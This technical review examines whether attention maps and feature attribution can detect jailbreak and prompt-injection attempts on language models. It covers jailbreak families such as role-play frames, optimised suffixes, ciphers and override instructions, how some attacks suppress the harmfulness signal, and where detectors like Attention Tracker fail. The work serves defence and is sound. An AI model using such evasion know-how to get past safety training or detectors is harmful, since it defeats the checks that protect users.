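# Attention Maps and Feature Attribution as Tools for Detecting Jailbreak Attempts

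## Jailbreak attempts and what a detector must do

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or word fragment at a time. Developers of chat models train them further to follow instructions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak attempt is a user's prompt meant to make the model answer a request it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines jailbreaks similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, as attempts by the system's main user to get round restrictions on the model's output.

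A detector can look for jailbreak prompts by inspecting their text or by inspecting the model while it reads them. An attention map shows how strongly each piece of text draws on earlier pieces, and feature attribution methods score each part of an input by its contribution to a chosen output. Whether these tools can detect jailbreak attempts depends on what the attacks look like and what the detector is for.

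### The main families

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreak prompts into seven families by mechanism, though other taxonomies group them differently. How much of the attack shows in the prompt's wording matters most for detection.

A role-play frame uses ordinary sentences to give the model a persona without limits, or to set the request inside a story, a game or a research project. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes a harmless example whose goal is to get advice on stopping others from pirating one's own work. One version presents this goal as a request for a film script about a character who protects their creations. The frame takes up nearly all of the text, but the goal is the same. A filter that had learned to flag requests for film scripts would wrongly flag this one.

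Other jailbreaks use machine-optimised strings. An algorithm searches for characters that make an affirmative reply more likely when added to the request. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against such strings, traces the approach to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches using the model's own gradients. The resulting strings are often gibberish, though attackers can constrain the search to make them read more naturally. NIST adds that strings tuned on an open model can also work on a closed one.

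Disguised requests put the same demand into a cipher, a spelling that replaces letters with symbols, or a less common language. Stylised requests tell the model to answer in a tone rarely used for refusals. According to NIST, disguises work because the model's general training covers the encoding but its safety training does not. NIST says role-play and style instructions work because they create a conflict between following the user and refusing harmful requests.

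Multi-turn persuasion spreads the attack over a conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack an Italian model, Minerva-7B, and collected 1,364 conversations with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each. Individual turns can look innocent, so a detector that scores one message at a time may miss the attack.

Attackers also combine these methods, and some tell the model that it now runs in a privileged mode. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists this method separately as "instruction override", and it is similar to a different kind of attack.

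### Prompt injection is a related attack

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and meant to replace the user's task. People often confuse the two terms, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a blog post. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, draw the line this way: they define a jailbreak by its goal and target, which are forbidden content and the model's own safety training, and an injection by how it works, which is that the attacker's text overrides a trusted instruction. Neither category contains the other. A translation tool that emits code on a hidden command has suffered an injection and no jailbreak. A persona prompt sent to a bare model, with no developer's instructions in place, is a jailbreak attempt with no instruction to override. (Their survey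 also counts a "direct" kind of injection, which the user types.)

A detector can use the position of text in the model's input to tell where that text came from. Damianakis and Psounis write the input as ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is outside data. The model receives all three as one sequence, a weakness that NIST compares to the flaw behind SQL injection attacks on databases. But the application that assembled the sequence has the starting position of each part, so a detector of hidden instructions can check whether the model is acting on *d*, which it should only read.

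In a jailbreak attempt, the same user writes the request and its disguise, usually in the same message. The application can separate that message from the system prompt but cannot split it further. Methods that detect prompt injection by comparing trusted with untrusted text therefore do not apply to jailbreaks without a new idea, and good results on injection do not automatically carry over.

### From prompt to first word

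Both methods of explanation read numbers that arise while the model processes a prompt. The software first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adds a chat template, special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token *t* at layer *l* as

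*h*ₜˡ = *h*ₜˡ⁻¹ + Attnˡ(*x*ₜ) + MLPˡ(*x*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜˡ is the activation, the vector of numbers the model computes for that token at that layer. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, then works on each token's vector separately.

Attention runs in many parallel units, the attention heads. Each head multiplies the activations by learned matrices to give every token a query, a key and a value. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

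A = softmax(QKᵀ/√*d* + M), output = AV

where *d* (a plain number here) is the length of a key vector. A query that matches a key well gets a high score. The causal mask M adds minus infinity wherever a token would look at a later one, which makes that weight exactly zero. Softmax exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their total. If the third token in a prompt scores 2, 1 and 0 against the first, the second and itself, its attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always sum to 1. An attention map displays A, for one head or averaged over several, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 such tables for every prompt.

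After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns these into probabilities for the first word of the reply. A reply that opens with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and many optimised attacks are designed to produce an opening such as "Sure". Researchers can therefore measure the model's tendency to refuse with a refusal score, such as the logit of a refusing first word minus that of a complying one. A gradient measures how fast a chosen output, such as this score, changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Obtaining attention weights, activations or gradients requires white-box access, the ability to read the model's weights and internal values, which customers of a closed service do not have.

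### Thresholds and errors

A detector calculates one number for each prompt, from the text or from part of the model's computation, and flags the prompt when the number passes a threshold. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) frames the task as a statistical test to distinguish legitimate inputs from attempts to bypass the safeguards. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses.

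Suppose a detector gives four jailbreak attempts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives five harmless prompts 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | False negative rate | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A service still has to pick one threshold, and when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false.

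### Present, recognised, successful

All these figures depend on labelling prompts as attacks or harmless inputs, and studies base the labels on different events. The event may be that the input contains an attack, that the model recognises it, meaning that the model's activations carry a trace of the harm or the intrusion, or that the attack succeeds. An attack may fail without any sign of recognition or succeed despite one.

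*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) shows how easily the meaning of "true positive" can shift. The paper tests a defence that bypasses layers whose activations look suspicious, using 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 benign ones, and reports 78 true positives. It counts a jailbreak prompt as a true positive if the output was disrupted or harmless, so the figure measures prevented harm rather than the share of attacks detected.

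A successful jailbreak also needs a definition, and papers differ on it. *DoubtProbe* (2026), another defence paper, has its judge label a response harmful only if it "materially assists the harmful request". Zhao and colleagues instead search the reply for stock refusal phrases. A rambling, useless answer without those phrases counts as safe under the first rule but as an acceptance under the second.

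Zhao and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether models recognize jailbreak requests as harmful. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template markers that follow it. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly lay closer to refused harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the template, activations grouped by whether the model refused or answered. They used such differences to extract one direction in activation space for harmfulness and another for refusal. To test these directions, they asked the model whether harmless prompts, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards yes, while pushing them along the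 refusal direction left it at "No". They also found that some jailbreak methods weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

This pattern does not hold for every attack. *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, reports it for the persona prompts known as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). But PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, drove the harmfulness signal negative while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both signals, leaving its prompts close to harmless ones. With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly once the model was writing its reply, which is late for a detector that has to act before the reply begins.

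In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) measured how well detectors recognize successful and failed prompt injections. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they compared 800 successful and 1,200 failed injections with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. PIShield is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, in this case to tell clean prompts from injected ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.898 on the failed attacks but only 0.637 on the successful ones. Attention Tracker relies on a focus score, which is the attention on the trusted instruction as a share of the attention on the instruction and outside data together. It reached 0.691 on the failed attacks and 0.949 on the successful ones. Over all the attacks, the two detectors scored nearly the same, at 0.793 for PIShield and 0.794 for Attention Tracker. On a second model, Gemma-4-26B, PIShield again did better on failed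 attacks and Attention Tracker on successful ones.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognize and reject a blatant injection, so a recognition signal is strongest on the attacks that do the least damage. Their test used one prompt template and adapted versions of the detectors, and they concede that differences in wording, length or attack type may explain part of the gap. Still, the detectors had similar scores but opposite weaknesses, which is reason enough to ask which event any detection result refers to.

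### What an explanation could add to a text filter

A text filter reads the prompt or the reply and returns a verdict. An explanation could also show where the attack is, so that a reviewer with a long conversation can go straight to the relevant sentence. It could also give a reason that the reviewer can check.

A detector can give reasons of that sort without looking inside the model. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a platform on which medical students question a simulated patient. Small language models score each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, and a simple classifier uses the four scores to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. The paper defines jailbreaks broadly enough to include off-task chatter.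 On 281 held-out messages, the most accurate classifier missed 18% of the jailbreaks, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. A teacher can look at a low score for medical relevance and disagree with it, but the scores describe only the message, not how the simulated patient's model processed it.

Ideally, a detector would also use a signal that does not depend on known wording. A filter trained on known phrases may miss the same request in a cipher, but the model has to decode the cipher to answer, so its activations should reflect the decoded request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harmfulness direction. Across the jailbreak methods they tried, its performance was comparable to or better than that of Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned for filtering. The CodeAttack result in *HARC* suggests that such a signal can also weaken.

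Location and reasons are useful only if they are right about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the model's output, while plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a map of the film-script prompt highlights the phrase "purely for fictional purposes". A reviewer would find this sensible, but if deleting the phrase doesn't change the refusal score, the map is plausible and probably unfaithful. Detection alone can work without a faithful explanation, since a pattern that merely correlates with attacks may separate them from harmless prompts, at least until the attacks change.

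A faithful explanation can also look wrong. When Zhao and colleagues removed the template markers that follow the user's text, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. A map that put heavy weight on those markers would look broken to most reviewers, because the markers mean nothing to a reader.

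## What attention maps show when a model reads a jailbreak prompt

The raw data behind an attention map is far too large to inspect by eye. Qwen3-14B, an open model, has 40 layers of 40 attention heads. For *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) recorded its attention weights for 2,397 prompts and the first 50 tokens of each reply, which took up about 600 gigabytes. A map that fits on a page omits nearly all of this data, and the same prompt can look different depending on how the data is reduced.

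### How to make a map

The analyst first chooses which token's attention to examine. Each row of the matrix A holds one token's attention weights. For early detection, the natural choice is the row for the last token in the prompt, from which the model generates the first word of its reply. The rows for the reply's tokens show what the model attended to while writing, but they become available later, when the reply may already be a refusal.

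The analyst then chooses which layers and heads to include. A map can show a single head, an average across heads, or the maximum, which is the largest weight any head assigned to each token. Averaging is common but can hide large differences between heads. The invented example below shows the same request on its own and inside a film-script frame. Each figure is the share of the last token's attention that falls on the words of the request.

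| Head | Plain request | Request in a frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Head 3 has lost four-fifths of its attention to the request, but the average hasn't moved. If the refusal depends on head 3, the averaged map doesn't show the one change that matters. The maximum falls here, but it would have stayed at 0.60 if another head had risen to that level. In a model with 1,024 heads, a drop of 0.48 in one head lowers the average by less than 0.0005, even when nothing offsets it. Finding out which heads a refusal depends on requires a different kind of experiment, in which heads are switched off.

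Finally, the software adds up the weights of word fragments to get one number per word and turns the numbers into colours. Plotting programs often give the darkest shade to the largest weight in each map, so a word with a weight of 0.30 in one prompt can look as dark as a word with a weight of 0.03 in another. Two maps are comparable only if they share a colour scale, and even then a longer prompt will look paler because the same total weight is spread over more words.

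### Attention on sensitive words

*Feint and Attack* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2024) maps attention in Llama2-7B-chat, averaging over layers and shading each word by its relative weight. The harmful verb and noun stood out in a plain harmful question and in a failed jailbreak attempt. In a successful attempt, which presented the request as a code-editing job, the darkest words were in the harmless editing instructions. The paper proposes that jailbreaks succeed by drawing the model's attention away from the sensitive words.

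They defined a score to test this on more than a few examples. For every generated token, layer and head, they rescaled the weights on the prompt's words to sum to 1, then averaged the weight per verb or noun, which they counted as the sensitive words. The version published at the IJCAI conference, *Feint and Attack* (2025), applied the score to five automated jailbreak methods on two Llama 2 models, using the 520 malicious requests of the AdvBench collection. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded.

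| Jailbreak method | Attention per sensitive word, 7B | Success, 7B | Attention per sensitive word, 13B | Success, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 12% | 0.0092 | 15% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 23% | 0.0091 | 29% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 28% | 0.0085 | 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 43% | 0.0072 | 67% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 65% | 0.0048 | 86% |

Methods that left less attention on sensitive words almost always succeeded more often. But this comparison uses five averages per model, so it doesn't show whether less attention goes with success among prompts built with the same method, and a detector has to judge single prompts. The pattern also depends on the definition of success. When the paper counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase, DeepInception succeeds 69% of the time on the 7B model and TAP 30%, although their attention scores are nearly the same. The success figures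 are somewhat unreliable. For ReNeLLM on the 7B model, different tables in the paper give 43%, 64.2% and 84.2%, the last two apparently for the same test.

Prompt length could produce much of this pattern without any distraction. If the weights on a prompt's words sum to 1, the average weight per word in a prompt of M words is 1/M. An average word would score 0.0096 in a prompt of about 104 words and 0.0053 in one of about 189. Any method that wraps the request in more text will therefore lower the score, whether or not the model treats the sensitive words differently from their neighbours. Dividing each score by the prompt's average weight per word would help separate the effect of length from distraction.

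The score also includes attention measured while the model writes its reply. A model writing a refusal attends to different words than one writing an answer, so low attention on the sensitive words may be partly a result of the jailbreak's success.

The 2024 version measured two further quantities on Llama2-7B-chat. One is the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ θᵢ log θᵢ, which is low when a few words take nearly all the attention and high when the attention is spread out. Four words with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal weights give 1.39. Average entropy was below 0.25 for plain harmful requests and above 0.33 for jailbreak prompts. It was also generally higher for jailbreak prompts than for harmless questions from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions. The other quantity is the share of attention that goes to the prompt when the model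 could also look back at its own reply. This was around 0.5 for plain harmful requests and could exceed 0.8 for jailbreak prompts, but harmless questions and jailbreak prompts differed little. Longer prompts can raise both numbers too: eight equal weights have an entropy of 2.08, and a long prompt gives the model more input to look back at. (The 2025 version describes its entropy measure as adjusted for the number of tokens.)

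Pu and colleagues built a defence on these measurements. It computes a risk score for the prompt. If the score passes a threshold, it adds a warning before the prompt that tells the model to look for harmful parts before answering. In 2024 the score combined the prompt's share of attention with the entropy. The 2025 version of *Feint and Attack* replaced the share with a second entropy, also calculated from attention weights. The table below gives that version's average success rates over nine jailbreak methods.

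| Defence | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Attention-based defence | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Self-Reminder achieves most of the reduction in attack success by adding a reminder to behave responsibly, without reading attention. The attention-based defence does slightly better, but its warning is also worded differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the risk score's effect. A fair test would give every prompt the same warning and measure what the score adds. The results are also attack success rates rather than detection rates, and they don't measure how many harmless prompts would receive the warning.

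### Attention on poems and prose

Sorokoletova and colleagues studied jailbreaks that don't depend on any single phrase. They took 1,197 harmful prose prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and used the model DeepSeek-R1 to turn them into 1,200 poems with the same harmful intent. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems, according to a panel of three judge models whose labels people then checked.

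Before examining attention, researchers removed poetic devices one at a time from 30 poems and added them to the matching prose. Removing rhyme changed the response from an unsafe answer to a refusal for 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose changed 7 refusals to unsafe answers, but in those cases the rhyme had forced the writer to replace an explicit harmful word with a milder one, and that replacement caused the change. No single device was necessary or sufficient to produce unsafe answers.

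To compare prompts of different lengths, they reduced each set of attention weights to 72 numbers. They took the maximum over the 40 heads, divided the first 50 tokens of the reply into three phases, and grouped the 40 layers into four blocks with similar attention. They sorted the prompt's text into six categories: figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting, technical terms, function words and punctuation. Each number is the mean attention to one category in one phase and one block of layers. Unlike a coloured map, these numbers let a program compare thousands of prompts, and a person can still tell what each number means.

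They then trained simple classifiers on the 72 numbers.

| Question put to the classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt a poem or prose? | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Among prose prompts, is the answer safe or unsafe? | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| Among poems, is the answer safe or unsafe? | 0.658 | 0.722 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on the two safety questions. More flexible classifiers did no better on them than the simple one, which suggests that the weak result was not due to using a simple classifier. The attention weights came from the first 50 tokens of the reply, so the classifiers could use attention from after the model had begun to answer or refuse, and they still got about a third of the cases wrong. The same features taken from the prompt alone would probably do no better as an early warning.

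Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model registers the poetic form but doesn't connect it with the harmful intent. The first claim calls for caution because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Taking the mean within each word category doesn't remove the effect of length, since each head still divides its attention over more tokens. The strongest signs of prose were higher attention to punctuation and function words, which shorter prompts might produce whatever their style. Taking the maximum over heads also discards changes in any head that isn't the strongest, as Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge, so a signal about safety could still be present in a few individual heads. They tested only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

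This result suggests that an attention-based classifier may learn to recognise a prompt's format instead of its harmful content. If the attacks in its training data are mostly poems or code-editing tasks and the harmless prompts are plain questions, it can score well that way, but it would then flag a harmless poem and miss a harmful request in plain prose.

### The 2019 debate over attention as explanation

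Both jailbreak studies rely on the assumption that attention weights reveal something about why a model answers as it does. Researchers disputed that assumption before chat models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested it on text classifiers, question-answering models and models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top that weighted the words before the final prediction.

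Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention shows which words matter, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared it with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the prediction changes when one word is removed. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation. When the task was telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other better than either did with attention. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the low correlations, because it mixes information from the whole text into the vector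 at every position. A weight on one position may therefore not be a weight on the word there.

"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing a model's attention weights changed its predictions. Randomly shuffling the weights 100 times per text often made little difference, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. The paper then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01, and frequently found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. A diabetes task was a partial exception, because a few words in the patient notes strongly indicated the positive cases, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

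Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from substitute weights. They objected that a model learns its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand, separately for each text, produces something the model would never have computed. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

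They ran four tests on the same kind of recurrent classifier:

- They froze the attention weights at equal values. On news topics the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960), so these datasets could not show anything about attention. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On short film reviews it was surprisingly stable. For negative cases in the diabetes data it varied a good deal, which makes the substitutes found there less striking.
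- They handed the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. On the longer film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the recurrent model.
- They trained a whole new model to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, though the attention differed less than in the hand-made substitutes. Its weights were poor guides for the simpler network, which scored only 0.700 with them on the longer reviews.

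The learned weights therefore carried information about which words were useful, while the substitute weights mostly did not. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that a model can make the same predictions with clearly different attention. They concluded that attention may or may not count as an explanation, depending on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

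Later work did not settle whether attention can explain a model's behaviour. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) used human studies to test how well attention-based explanations help people understand a model, and concluded that they can't serve as explanations. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) surveys the debate. It cites an argument that the answer depends heavily on the task, and a finding that attention in transformers follows syntax, which would make it informative about a model's general behaviour. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists fixes that researchers proposed after the criticism. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods already measure the importance of inputs directly.

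Neither 2019 paper tested a chat model, so their numbers don't apply to one, but the reason Jain and Wallace gave for the weak correlations still does. Every layer of a transformer mixes information between positions, and by the middle of the network the vector at the word "script" may contain information from much of the sentence before it. Dozens of layers also separate most attention weights from the first word of the reply, whereas the recurrent classifiers had one attention layer just below the output. Raw weights are unlikely to be a better guide in a chat model.

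### Attention sinks

Raw attention maps of chat models have another problem, which is that much of the attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured this on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In every layer but the bottom two, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token. A token that receives large weights without a matching role in the meaning of the text is called an attention sink.

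Sinks are useful partly because softmax weights sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the activations. The first token's key vector is also short, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce a high score. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) also treats sinks as useful to the model. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that also process images, cites one account in which the sink regulates how much information mixes between tokens, but also newer work arguing that the sink holds structured information about the whole input. Deleting the sink from every analysis may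 therefore discard some of that information.

An attention sink, such as the first token, can change how an analyst reads a jailbreak map. Suppose the first token takes 0.60 of the attention in one prompt and a sensitive word takes 0.04. In a second prompt, the first token takes 0.80 and the same word takes 0.02, so attention to the word has halved. But if the analyst removes the first token and rescales the rest, the word has 10% of the remaining attention in both prompts. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that a jailbreak drew attention away from a word means little unless the analyst also reports how they treated the sink.

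The strength of the sink also differs from head to head. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1, so averaging the two heads mixes quite different patterns. Sinks can also occur later in the prompt. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in intermediate layers, a word repeated many times in a row receives about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. A jailbreak prompt padded with repeated words could therefore produce a dark band on the map that has little to do with its request.

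### Norm weighting and attention rollout

A head's output for a token is a weighted sum of value vectors, Σ αⱼvⱼ, but the attention map shows only the weights αⱼ. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of each whole contribution, ‖α*f*(x)‖, where *f*(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. If a sink has a weight of 0.80 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.08. A sensitive word with a weight of 0.10 and a transformed vector of length 2 has a contribution of length 0.20, which is 2.5 times the sink's, even though the map gives the sink eight times the weight.

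Norm weighting fixes the most obvious defect with little extra computation, since the model has already computed the vectors. It still covers only one layer, and it measures a vector's length but not its direction, so a large contribution may push the model towards refusing, answering, or neither.

Attention rollout deals with depth. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it to trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens. The method averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result in equal parts with the identity matrix I, because each token also passes its own vector straight on to the next layer. It then multiplies the layers together:

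Āˡ = ½Aˡ + ½I, R = Āᴸ ⋯ Ā² Ā¹

Suppose a model with two layers reads three tokens. In layer 2, the third token gives 0.6 of its attention to the second token and 0.4 to itself. In layer 1, the second token gives 0.5 to the first and 0.5 to itself, while the third attends only to itself. A map of layer 2 shows no link between the third token and the first. After averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix I, the link from third to second in layer 2 is 0.3 and the link from second to first in layer 1 is 0.25, so rollout gives the first token a score of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The second token gets 0.225 and the third 0.70, so the scores sum to 1.

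*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* found that rollout and a related method, attention flow, agreed better than raw attention with gradients and with scores from blanking out words. Attention flow treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that these tests compared the methods only with raw attention and with measures taken from the same network. Its own method adds gradients for a chosen output, which brings it closer to feature attribution. This matters for refusals because rollout produces the same map whether one asks why the model refused or why it nearly answered.

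Rollout also assumes that the layers combine the input tokens linearly according to the attention weights, as the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes. It ignores the MLPs and the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could spread information, not of how the model's activations develop.

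Attention sinks make this much worse in a chat model. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it in the multiplication stays there. If every other token gave half its attention to the first token in each of 32 layers, the share left for the rest of the prompt would shrink by a quarter per layer, leaving 0.75³², or about 0.01%, after all 32. The rolled-out map would show one dark token followed by an almost blank prompt. An analyst has to remove or discount the sink first, and the result depends on how they do it.

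### Using a map to investigate a prompt

Attention maps are most useful for comparing two versions of one prompt. For each head, an analyst investigating the film-script jailbreak can draw one map with the frame and another with harmless filler of the same length in its place, using the same colour scale and treating the first token the same way in both. If a few heads shift attention from the request to the frame, but not to the filler, the frame and those heads may be contributing to the jailbreak. In a long conversation, the same comparison can help identify a turn worth reading closely. Detectors that reduce such shifts to a single number build on this idea.

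A map can't establish that the shift caused the answer, and an unchanged map doesn't show that the model processed two prompts alike. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which is not a jailbreak study, examined what happens when a prompt tells a model not to use a certain word. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, attention to its mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 both times. The averaged map didn't show whether the instruction had worked, though averaging over heads and layers could have hidden a difference in one head.

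Testing a suspicion requires changing something, such as deleting the frame, and measuring the refusal score again.

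## Detectors that measure where attention goes

A detector must reduce an attention map to one number that it can compare with a threshold. Attention Tracker, a widely tested detector of this kind, looks for prompt injection rather than jailbreak attempts. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) based it on an observation about Llama 3 8B. They gave the model an instruction, such as to judge the sentiment of a sentence, followed by the data it should work on, and examined the attention from the last input token. With clean data, certain heads in the early and middle layers directed much of this attention to the instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, those heads shifted attention away from the original instruction and towards the injected one. They call this the distraction effect.

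They also compared several styles of injection, ranging from a new instruction added to the data to a fake completion message combined with an order to disregard everything before it. The more often a style succeeded, the less attention the original instruction received, summed over all heads. Like Pu and colleagues' comparison of five jailbreak methods, this is a trend across a handful of averages, and it doesn't show that the lost attention causes the model to obey the injected instruction.

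### Choosing the heads

Most heads show no clear distraction effect, so Attention Tracker first finds the ones that do. It does this only once for each model, using synthetic examples. The instruction is "Say" followed by a random word. GPT-4 writes 30 random sentences as harmless data. Each attack is one of these sentences followed by a stock order to ignore the instruction and say something else. For every input, Attention Tracker records how much of the last token's attention each head gives to the instruction. Each head then has 30 values for harmless inputs and 30 for attacks.

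Attention Tracker keeps a head if

μ(harmless) − *k*σ(harmless) > μ(attack) + *k*σ(attack)

where μ is the mean of the 30 values, σ is their standard deviation and *k* is 4. Suppose a head has a mean of 0.60 on harmless inputs and 0.20 on attacks, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. The left side is 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44 and the right side is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, so the head stays. If the first standard deviation were 0.06, the left side would be 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 and the head would drop out, even though the gap between the means hasn't changed. The rule therefore favours heads that react the same way every time over heads that react strongly on average.

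Hung and colleagues tested different values of *k* on Llama 3 8B, using a public set of prompt injections from the company deepset. The approximate counts below are based on the model's 1,024 heads.

| *k* | Share of heads kept | Number of heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| 0 | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
| 1 | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 22 | 0.985 |
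| 4 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

Averaging over every head loses much of the signal, as the invented four-head example in the previous section suggests. Three heads do as well as 22, but a single head does much worse, probably because there are no other heads to even out its errors. The deepset data also supply half of the paper's main results, so the choice of *k* = 4 may have benefited from the test data. Any benefit would be small, since *k* = 3 scores almost the same.

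Hung and colleagues describe Attention Tracker as training-free. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, object that choosing heads from labelled examples is a form of training, so the choice can fail when real inputs differ from the synthetic ones. They also note that Attention Tracker uses only heads whose attention to the instruction falls during an attack. A head whose attention to the instruction reliably rises would be just as informative, but the method drops it. Their variant, AttnDA, weights every head by how well it separates attacks from harmless inputs.

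### The focus score

Once it has its heads, Attention Tracker computes a focus score for each new input. In the public code, the score for one head is

FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

where A(I) is the last token's total attention on the instruction and A(D) is its total attention on the data. The software averages this over the selected heads and flags the input if the average is below a threshold.

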